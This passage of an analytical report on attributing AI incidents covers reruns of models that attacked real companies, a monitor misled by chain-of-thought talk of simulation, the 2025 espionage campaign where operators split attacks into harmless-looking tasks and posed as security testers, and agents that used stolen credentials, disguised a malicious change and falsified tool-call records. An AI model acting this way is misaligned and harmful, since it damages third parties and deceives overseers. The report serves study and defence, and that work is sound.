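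Opus 4.7's behaviour depended instead on whether it believed the target was in scope. Adding a registration record that showed the company to be a real, long-established business barely changed how often the model engaged with its site (69% of reruns before, 67% after). A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut engagement to 23%, nearly all of it only reading, and a firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. These results support the model's written explanation that it thought the target was in scope, but it had hardly examined that assumption. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

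The research model's decision to stop was not typical. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original transcript accurately recorded one run but could not show how the model usually behaves. The reruns undercut the tentative optimism about newer models expressed in July.

Some causes may never appear in the model's reasoning. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun it. The set-up also contributed. When researchers gave the research model a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering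 that its original target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the command for doing so didn't work.

A model's recorded reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, found an OpenAI model planning in its chain of thought to cheat on a test. They also found that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide them and keep cheating. Anthropic cites its own tests and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues as evidence that models don't always write down everything that influences them. In its March review, METR recommended deeper investigation of reasoning that conceals misaligned aims.

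An investigator can still learn a good deal from a chain of thought, but incriminating passages deserve more weight than exculpatory ones. If a model writes that it is about to attack a named company and then does so, there are few innocent explanations. If it writes that everything is simulated, it might be sincerely mistaken or might have reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion, and the text would read much the same in either case. Admissions made afterwards are weaker evidence than plans written beforehand, because the wording of a question can change the model's answer.

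Reading the actions before the reasoning also helps. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the chain of thought, because references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model mainly because that model had written about the harm, so discarding the reasoning would be a mistake.

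Training records partly explained where the behaviour came from. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models and didn't become more common as training went on, so training didn't obviously reward them. The records also showed that Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked it. Anthropic released the version without those tasks, which employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The decision bears directly on responsibility, but victims could not have discovered it from server logs.

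### The espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected customers using Claude to break into other organisations. It knew at once which model was involved because it was serving that model itself, but identifying the customers was difficult.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company could see operators using a framework they had built around its programming agent, Claude Code. The framework divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

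Anthropic also used the pace and volume of requests in its logs to estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps, such as using stolen credentials. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic (2025) corrected its description of that pace from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could not check either version because they did not have the logs.

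Over ten days the company banned accounts, notified victims and coordinated with authorities. It then publicly attributed the campaign, with "high confidence", to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The full report doesn't explain how the company reached that conclusion.

Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave part of the explanation in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

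The overlap in infrastructure may be the strongest of these clues, but its strength depends on details Anthropic didn't publish, such as whether other groups could have rented the same servers. The working hours are consistent with office staff in China, but they could fit either a ministry or a private contractor, and they are easy to fake.

### What critics said was missing

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own logs. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism and points out that government advisories on Chinese espionage have included detailed indicators. Without indicators, organisations couldn't check whether they were victims too.

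Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. She said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American service when they could use private models of their own. She suggested they wanted to be seen. One could also take this as a reason to doubt the attribution, though Saade didn't.

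Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. That helps defenders at those organizations, but it doesn't let anyone else test the claim about China. Publishing the indicators might not have allowed that either, since indicators are more useful for confirming an intrusion than for identifying its sponsor.

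The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about the campaign, but its letter took the facts from the company's own report and so didn't corroborate them. Anthropic's coordination with authorities gave them an opportunity to check its findings, but that isn't a government endorsement. In September 2026, Anthropic referred to the same operation as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". It didn't explain the softer wording, which may just be loose drafting, but an intelligence analyst would distinguish "suspected" from "high confidence".

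### Finding the human behind the model

The two Anthropic cases were difficult for opposite reasons. In the test runs, the company knew from the start that it was the operator, but spent weeks working out why its models had behaved as they did. In the espionage case, the model had largely followed instructions, and the logs showed how the operators had deceived it but couldn't directly show who employed those operators.

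Finding the human can take several steps, from an account to a person, then to an organisation, then to whoever commissioned the work. A developer may complete only some of these steps. For example, Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, through an account the agency's operation used and the sites' shared hosting. It found signs that customers with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo might be paying, but couldn't confirm who they were.

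AI has also weakened some of the clues investigators once used to recognise state operations. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because models give individuals abilities that used to require a well-funded team. One group used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, probe foreign government networks and collect material on military doctrine. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security company. The students might have had a government client, but Anthropic doesn't say they did. Their case makes it riskier to infer a state sponsor from the choice of targets, which was one of Klein's arguments in 2025.

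Anthropic's more recent attributions give outsiders more to check. The 2026 report includes indicators for several groups. It links one Russian espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, which other investigators had already described, and notes that Microsoft had separately reported on its method of attacking people through hotel wifi. In another case, a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic had the prompts and drafts, and the project's researchers independently confirmed who was involved.

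## Why developers' records may be missing or false, and how they can be made checkable

Anthropic could investigate the espionage campaign and the fake news sites because the operators used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on private machines, no developer would have had a record, and investigators would have depended on whatever the operators left behind or on the company that rented them the hardware. Chan and colleagues suggest that such companies could be important partners in overseeing large deployments of this kind. However, open weights let anyone who recovers the prompts rerun the model without the developer's help.

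Developers can also lose the ability to monitor models they have supplied to a customer. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models, and no way to shut them down, once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The claim helped Anthropic's case, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk and accused it of interfering in military uses of its technology. But the Pentagon was well placed to contradict the claim if it was false. If one of these models caused harm, the military would hold any logs, and Anthropic could rerun the incident only if the military shared them.

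Some commercial customers have similar privacy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as storing no prompts or responses on disk after answering a request, and OpenAI offers approved customers similar terms. OpenAI separately collects account details and usage statistics that contain no customer content. An investigator might therefore learn which account was active and roughly how heavily it used the model, but not what the operator asked for or what the model did.

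### How long customers' records last

Most business customers' prompts and outputs are kept for a while. The table gives the main retention terms for customers who connect their own software to a model through an API or who reach it through a cloud company. Most of these terms were current in November 2026, but the standard terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* date from November 2025, and those in Google's *Abuse monitoring* date from February 2026.

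| Service | How long prompts and outputs last | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | OpenAI keeps none | The customer, if anyone |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Up to 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, from Anthropic | At least 30 days by default | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable, through Amazon Bedrock | Up to 30 days | Amazon |
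| Claude Opus 4.8, through Amazon Bedrock | Amazon keeps none | The customer, if anyone |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | Google |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Up to 90 days, flagged prompts only | Google |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | Google, inside the customer's environment |

Keeping records for thirty days would have been enough for the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI traced a week after it ended. It would have been much too short for the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic discovered in August. Anthropic still had the transcripts because they came from its own tests, which the customer terms don't cover. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, argues that even the six-month minimum that EU law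 sets for some systems may be too short. An attacker can compromise an agent gradually, and the early logs may expire before anyone notices.

Developers can keep a record much longer if it triggers a safety alert. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for two years and the classifier's scores for seven, so in the third year an investigator might find the scores but not the conversation. If no classifier flags an attack, the records of it are deleted on the ordinary schedule. Google Cloud by default exempts large customers with a negotiated master agreement from its 90-day logging of flagged prompts.

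Developers can make exceptions to zero retention when they suspect serious harm. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to withdraw it from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises written notice beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but would also warn a dishonest one. Withdrawing zero retention also can't recover data that OpenAI never stored.

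Buying a model through a cloud company can also change who has the evidence. AWS's *Data retention* states that Amazon keeps Fable customers' prompts in its own systems and doesn't share them with Anthropic, so an investigator tracing an attack run there would have to ask Amazon for them. It is less clear who holds the evidence on Google's cloud. Google requires customers of Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's monitoring software examines the data there.

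### Logs in the customer's hands

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day data retention even for customers who previously had none. It argued that some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. For example, someone trying to defeat a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, and a spy may split the work among many sessions and accounts.

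Companies in regulated industries objected to the data retention requirement, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own internal use. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period for Fable and Mythos, although eligible customers may use Fable with zero retention for a limited time.

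Anthropic intends this as an interim step toward a system that keeps logs but lets the customer hold them. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic's software will analyse logs in the customer's own cloud account and send any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar design, in which OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but sees none of the content unless the customer chooses to share it.

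This is better for attribution than having no log. A company has good reason to hand over its records if a hacker stole its credentials, but to delete them if its own staff ran the attack. Developers decide which customers are eligible for these terms, so an obvious criminal is unlikely to get them, but investigators could still find in some cases that the suspect controls the main evidence.

### Gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts

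Even when a developer keeps its logs, they may be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and estimated how much was missing from them. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Because the sample was small, the true figure could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

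Part of the gap arose because the agents' containers, the temporary software environments they worked in, sometimes reset and erased records of recent activity. Some transcripts also seemed to end early.

The estimate assumes that the board was complete. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to machines that ran it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR considers this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and METR never saw an agent succeed, but it couldn't rule it out. The copy also doesn't include files that agents exchanged through outside services.

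The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The estimates are probably accurate enough to put the main events in order. Matching one command to one line in a victim's log would be harder because hundreds of agents were working at once.

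METR found falsifications in the agents' records of their own tool calls in at least 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts itself. The investigators saw no sign that it had, but they couldn't search its systems directly.

### Too much evidence to read

METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. For example, a transcript of three million tokens might contain roughly two million words, which would take about 133 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 85 years of full-time work.

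The AI agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, often in teams where some agents managed others. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice some of the errors, and they expect that others remain.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second analyst, running the same model, review the episode, which made the bias worse. The second analyst suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because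 other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

A consistent bias of this kind is more damaging than random mistakes, which would partly cancel out over a thousand transcripts. It matters most for questions of motive, because a sympathetic account of why an agent acted may seem plausible even to someone who reads the passage. Investigators can check a count of messages against the raw data fairly easily. A second reading by a model from another developer might help, though that model could have biases of its own. Analysts could also judge the actions first, without seeing the agent's reasoning, which helped one of Anthropic's monitors with Mythos 5.

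METR still thinks the AI analysts were worth using, because people could not have covered so much material in the time available. But it is less confident that it understands this incident than it would be with a simpler one that people could investigate by hand.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Nobody can recover an action that no system recorded, but developers can let outsiders check whether a record has changed since a particular date. Pustozerova and her co-authors, who drew on input from 23 experts, want records of an agent's context and memory to be checkable in this way, partly because a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs.

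The usual method relies on hashes, the short signatures that investigators use to recognise malware. A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single character of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the latest record and the previous hash:

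h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash after adding that record. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h(0). For a log of three records, the developer computes h(1) from h(0) and r(1), then h(2) from h(1) and r(2), then h(3) from h(2) and r(3). If someone later alters r(1), all three hashes change. Anyone who kept the original h(3) can recompute the chain and see that the log no longer matches. Deleting or reordering records also breaks the match.

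A chain is inconvenient when the developer wants to reveal only one record. To check r(1) against h(3), an outsider also needs r(2) and r(3), which might be other customers' conversations. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each record separately, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single top hash remains.

Suppose a log has eight records and the developer wants to prove that r(3) is among them. It gives the outsider r(3), its position in the log, and three hashes. The outsider then:

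1. hashes r(3) and combines the result with the hash of r(4);
2. combines that result with the hash covering r(1) and r(2);
3. combines that result with the hash covering r(5) to r(8), and compares the answer with the top hash.

If they match, r(3) was in the log. Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned in its second search, it would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

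These hashes normally reveal nothing about the other records. But someone who suspects what a short record contains could hash that guess and see whether it matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

### What a deposited hash proves

A developer that keeps all the hashes to itself can alter a record and hide the change by recomputing every hash that depends on it. To prevent this, it has to deposit the top hash with an outsider, such as a regulator or a public register, and keep doing so as the log grows. Any later change to the part of the log that a deposited hash covers will then produce a mismatch with that hash.

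Investigators can also use the deposit to detect selective disclosure. If the developer supplies the hashes of all the records, investigators can confirm that those hashes produce the deposited top hash, then see which records the developer left out.

In the Hugging Face case, hourly deposits would have let METR check whether anyone had altered the messages of 8 to 13 July before OpenAI copied the board on the 20th. But OpenAI would have needed to compute the hashes on a machine that the agents couldn't control, and the agents could still have changed anything written since the last deposit.

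A deposited hash doesn't show that a record was true or that the log was complete when the developer hashed it. If an agent has already falsified an entry, the hash only preserves the false version. Activity lost in a container reset would leave nothing to hash, and a developer could switch off logging for a sensitive run. The developer could also keep two versions of a log and deposit a different top hash with each of two outsiders, who would discover this only by comparing the hashes.

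A hash can't restore a conversation that the developer has deleted, but it can authenticate a surviving copy, which would be useful when customers hold the logs. If the developer deposits a hash of each exchange as it happens, a record that the customer later edits won't match its hash, and a customer that deletes an exchange will have no matching record to supply. Customers may object that even a hash is a trace of their data, so their contracts would have to allow these deposits.

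Whenever a staff reviewer opens a customer's retained conversation, Anthropic records the access in what it calls a tamper-proof log, which reviewers can't suppress or modify. But an investigator would have to take Anthropic's word that the log is intact unless an outsider holds a hash of it.

### Network logs and agent identifiers

To check whether an entry was true when it was written, investigators need a record that someone else made. If a transcript shows an agent only reading documentation, but the network company recorded a large upload from the agent's machine at the same time, the transcript is probably wrong or incomplete. Hugging Face made this kind of comparison when it matched commands from the machine on Modal to its own server logs.

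Such comparisons need accurate times on both sides. The July transcripts lacked these, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that accurate timing can be a problem in distributed systems because their clocks may disagree. Most internet traffic is also encrypted, so a network log may show where data went and how much, but not what it contained.

Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which would show a website or other service that it is dealing with an AI agent, and which one. Unlike watermarks, which mark only the text, images or audio a model produces, identifiers would also cover actions the agent takes through tools. If the requests reaching Hugging Face had carried an identifier registered to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have named the operator without waiting for OpenAI to find the link.

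Identifiers work best when the operator is willing to be traced, since someone running an open-weight model can leave them off. A developer could attach them at the edge of its own network, where its agents shouldn't be able to remove them, but requests could still lose the identifiers if the agents relay them through other people's machines, as OpenAI's did. An attacker might also copy another company's identifier to implicate that company, so services would need a way to verify that each identifier is genuine, such as a cryptographic signature.

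Both methods collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. A network log covers everyone who uses the connection. A permanent identifier could let websites recognise the same person's agent and combine what they knew about that person's purchases, travel and reading. Chan and colleagues discuss the risks of lost privacy and concentrated power, and they call for more study instead of immediate adoption. An identifier that changed from site to site would reduce the tracking, provided only the company operating the agent could link it to an account. But investigators would then need that company's records to identify the user, and the company may have deleted them after 30 days.

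## What intelligence agencies can see and what they cannot

Agent identifiers and deposited hashes work only if the company running the model cooperates. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence about operators who want to stay hidden. They get much of it through signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications or entering foreign networks.

A victim's logs rarely identify more than a machine. Signals intelligence can sometimes identify the person using it and the organisation behind them, though Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* treats it as one source among several, alongside technical forensics, human sources, history and geopolitics.

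### How signals intelligence traces an attack

Even when traffic is encrypted, an agency that taps a network can see which machines connect to each other, when, and how much data they exchange. It can use these patterns to trace an attacker through a proxy, a machine that relays traffic to disguise its origin. If it taps both sides of the proxy, it can look for bursts of data that arrive on one connection and leave on another a moment later.

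One match means little on a busy proxy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the proxy has 1,000 incoming connections, and that an unrelated one has a 1 in 10 chance of showing a burst at the right moment. After one burst, about 100 unrelated connections still fit. After six independent bursts, the expected number is:

1,000 × (1/10)⁶ = 0.001

A connection that matches all six bursts is almost certainly the attacker's. AI agents take thousands of actions, which gives an agency more bursts to compare, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face spread their actions across many short-lived machines.

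Hackers usually control their malware through command servers. An agency that gets into one can copy the commands, find other victims and see where the operators log in from. If the operators log in through another proxy, the agency has to repeat the work on that proxy.

Intercepted conversations are more useful for establishing who gave an order and why. The operators' browsing can also help. An American source quoted in de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* said that in late 2015 hackers from the US National Security Agency (NSA) got into the phones of several senior Russian intelligence officers and learned that the Russians had searched for news of a hacking attack just before it happened. Those searches suggest that they knew about the plan.

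An agency learns the most when it is already inside the attackers' network and can watch them prepare. The United States and the Netherlands each reportedly had this kind of access in 2014.

### North Korea and the Sony attack

In late 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures. They wiped data, published salaries and private emails, and threatened a terrorist attack if the studio released *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. Within weeks, the US government blamed North Korea, but some private security companies doubted that North Korea was responsible.

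The FBI's director replied to the doubters the following January in a speech, *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat* (Comey, 2015). He said that the data-wiping malware had clear links to earlier North Korean malware, that the hackers' tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and media, and that FBI behavioural analysts had matched the hackers' writing to previous North Korean attacks. All three comparisons assume that the government attributed the earlier attacks correctly, so they wouldn't persuade anyone who also doubted those attributions.

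Comey then revealed a more independent clue, which he had urged the intelligence agencies to declassify. The hackers usually sent threats and posted statements through proxies, but several times they mistakenly connected directly, from addresses "exclusively used by the North Koreans". Outsiders could at least assess whether this was plausible. Just Security's *Text of FBI Director’s Remarks* quotes the journalist Russell Brandom, who argued that a third party would struggle to hijack a North Korean internet connection because the government controls nearly all of them.

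Twelve days after the speech, the public learned of a source that Comey hadn't mentioned. CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015) relays a New York Times report, citing current and former officials, that the NSA had broken into the Chinese networks connecting North Korea to the internet and planted malware in networks that North Korean hackers used. Officials described the result as an "early warning radar", but the agencies linked the attack on Sony to North Korea only after it had happened.

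The report makes the US finding more credible but slightly weakens the argument from the addresses. If the NSA could get inside North Korea's networks, another country's agency might have got in and launched an attack from there. Few attackers could do this, and nobody has offered evidence that any did.

### The Dutch view of Cozy Bear

In the summer of 2014, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, entered a computer network in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. It turned out to belong to Cozy Bear, a Russian group that had been attacking governments and companies since 2010. (Microsoft's name for the group is Midnight Blizzard, to which Anthropic linked a Russian operation in 2026.)

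According to de Volkskrant, about ten people usually worked in the room, and a security camera in the corridor recorded everyone who came and went. The AIVD also got into the camera, compared its pictures of the visitors with those of known Russian spies, and concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, led the group. Data from a victim's server could not have shown the SVR's role.

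The access also helped defenders. When Cozy Bear attacked the US State Department that November, the Dutch told the Americans where the group's command servers were. For 24 hours the Americans kept cutting the servers off and the Russians kept trying to reconnect. A year later, the AIVD watched the group break into the Democratic Party's systems and warned the Americans. The intelligence showed what the hackers took but didn't make their purpose obvious, and the Americans took months to understand that the Russians were interfering in an election.

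Both stories rest on anonymous sources, six of them in the Dutch case, and the AIVD declined to comment. Some of the sources also wanted to be believed. The paper says US agencies leaked details eagerly because Donald Trump wouldn't acknowledge the Russian interference. The accounts are detailed and plausible, but outsiders have never been able to examine the intercepted material.

The Dutch access was partly luck and lasted between 1 and 2.5 years. An agency that isn't already inside the right network when an attack begins may never get an equivalent view of it.

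### Foreign operators and stolen weights

These methods should work well on AI incidents with human operators abroad. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China in 2025, the company could read the operators' prompts but couldn't directly see who employed them. An agency inside the employer's network might find the order to attack or a payroll. But it might not know which model the hackers had used or how much of the work the model had done, so each source would be much more useful with the other.

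Signals intelligence may be even more valuable when the operators run an open-weight model on their own machines, because no developer has a record of the activity. An agency with access to those machines could copy the AI agents' transcripts, including their chain of thought. It might therefore learn more about an attack by agents than about one by people, who don't usually write down their reasons for each command.

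AI agents may leave intelligence agencies less human conversation to intercept. Ten hackers have to coordinate with each other, whereas one person directing many agents can do most of the coordination through prompts. An agency might still intercept orders from that person's superiors, but a hobbyist or lone criminal has no superiors.

Agencies could also help trace stolen weights. Weights are large files, so a thief may have to move an unusual amount of data. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. An agency inside the thief's network could hash the file, and an exact match with the developer's hash would identify the model. But if the thief had trained the model further, or stored the weights less precisely to save memory, the hash would be different. The agency would then need the developer's help to compare the weights directly or to test how the model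 behaves.

Agencies tend to watch people they already consider important. They might not have been watching the undergraduates in Hunan whom Anthropic caught looking for flaws in security products. As models let more people carry out sophisticated attacks, a larger share of attackers will probably be new to the agencies.

### When nobody gave an order

Signals intelligence would have been of little use in attributing the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says nobody ordered the break-in. If an agency had recorded every call and message between OpenAI's staff from 8 to 13 July, it would presumably have found discussion of tests and servers, but no plan to attack Hugging Face.

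The agents' messages to each other would have explained a lot, but the message board they used was on OpenAI's own servers. An agency watching the wider internet might have recorded encrypted traffic from those servers to the services the agents had hijacked, and so traced the attack to OpenAI. It still couldn't have told from that traffic whether a person had ordered the attack.

An agency that finds no order also has to consider whether it would have intercepted one. Suppose investigators start with a 50% probability that a human ordered an attack. If the agency would have picked up such an order 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 17%. If it would have picked up the order only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. Finding no order is therefore very weak evidence that none was given, unless the agency watches the suspected operator closely.

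Comey compared the FBI to a police officer patrolling a street with solid 50-foot walls on either side. The officer can see that the street is clear but has no idea what is happening in the houses behind the walls. Sony opened its systems to the FBI as soon as it discovered the attack. An AI developer that is itself the source of an attack has more reason to hesitate before giving the FBI that access.

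Foreign agencies might be less restricted by American law. One that had hacked into OpenAI could have read the message board. There is no public evidence that any did, and an agency with that access would be reluctant to reveal it by publishing an attribution.

### The legal limits on collection in the United States

US agencies can generally hack networks in Russia or North Korea without help from an American company. When the evidence is on an American company's servers, the agencies need legal authority to get it. For foreign intelligence, that authority has come mainly from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

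Section 702 of the act let agencies require American communications companies to help them collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force remain valid until they expire. Lawmakers say the court approved the latest in March. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

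After that, unless Congress acts, agencies will generally need an individual order under an older part of FISA, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

Neither route gives an agency access to a US developer's records of its own tests. OpenAI's agents were not foreigners abroad, and a company testing its own model is not normally an agent of a foreign power. If an agency suspected an employee of stealing weights for a foreign government, it could seek an order against that employee, but the order wouldn't give it general access to the company's transcripts.

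When a foreign hacker uses an American model, by contrast, the prompts are messages from a foreigner abroad to a server in the United States, which is roughly what Section 702 was meant for. The developer would have to count as an "electronic communication service provider", and the information would have to fit an approved category. Mondaq's *Congress again approaches deadline for extending FISA 702 authorities* lists counterterrorism, foreign governments, countering proliferation and international counternarcotics. Hackers working for a foreign government would fit, but an independent ransomware gang might not. Because the court's orders are classified, outsiders can't tell whether any AI company has received a demand.

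The table applies these rules to three situations, assuming that the developer does count as a provider.

| Situation | Until March 2027 | Afterwards, if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state's hackers use an American model from abroad | Agencies can collect their messages under Section 702 | Agencies need an individual order |
| An independent criminal abroad uses an American model | Only if the information fits an approved category | Unlikely to meet the test for an individual order |
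| A US developer's model escapes during a test | Section 702 doesn't apply | An individual FISA order would not normally be available |

Even a valid demand can't produce prompts that the developer never stored because the customer had a zero-retention contract.

Congress is also arguing about what agencies may do with messages they have already collected. The FBI can search them for Americans' communications without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites official figures showing that in 2025 the FBI ran 7,413 of these searches, down from 119,383 in 2022, and the Section 702 programme had an estimated 349,823 targets. FISA treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so if the warrant requirement that privacy advocates want becomes law, the FBI might need a warrant to search the messages for the name of a US developer whose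 weights had disappeared.

Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that one Republican senator wants to renew Section 702 by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. In June, two senior Republican senators had asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

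These limits apply to collecting foreign intelligence. Police and prosecutors have other ways to demand a company's records, and an agency can always ask for them.

### Models on classified networks

When the government runs a model itself, as the Pentagon has done with Anthropic's, it can become the main holder of evidence. It then has any logs of the model's use, while the developer still has the training records and its own copy of the weights.

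Suppose a model on a classified network deleted intelligence files without being asked. The agency running it could probably establish which account and model version had acted. To explain the behaviour, the agency might want to run experiments like those Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, but it would need training records that only the developer has. The developer would also need a transcript that only the agency can release. Developer staff with security clearances could use both, but only if the agency gave them access.

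The agency would also be investigating its own conduct while deciding which facts were secret. It might have a good reason to classify the transcript, such as protecting a spy named in it. But an agency hiding a careless prompt could give the same reason, and the public couldn't tell the difference. Members of the congressional intelligence committees could ask to see the logs, but only if someone told them about the incident.

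### What agencies have contributed so far

No intelligence agency is publicly known to have helped attribute any of the main AI incidents of 2026. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement, but the published accounts of that case and the others credit the companies themselves or independent researchers. Agencies may have helped in private, but they had little to add in these cases because the operator was an American company that eventually identified itself.

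In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, writes that the FTC chairman leads it jointly with Clayton.

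Neither report mentions the task force having any power to investigate incidents or demand companies' records. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies in his other job, so he could ask them about a suspected foreign operator, and the FTC has investigative powers. But leading the task force doesn't change what FISA allows. Trump announced the task force about a week after AI executives signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself, which doesn't suggest that he meant it to investigate incidents.

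### What secrecy costs

Comey told the people who doubted his conclusion about the Sony hack that they "don't have the facts that I have". He was right, and without those facts they couldn't check his conclusion. He said he wanted to show the public as much as possible about why the FBI was confident, while showing hackers as little as possible about how it knew.

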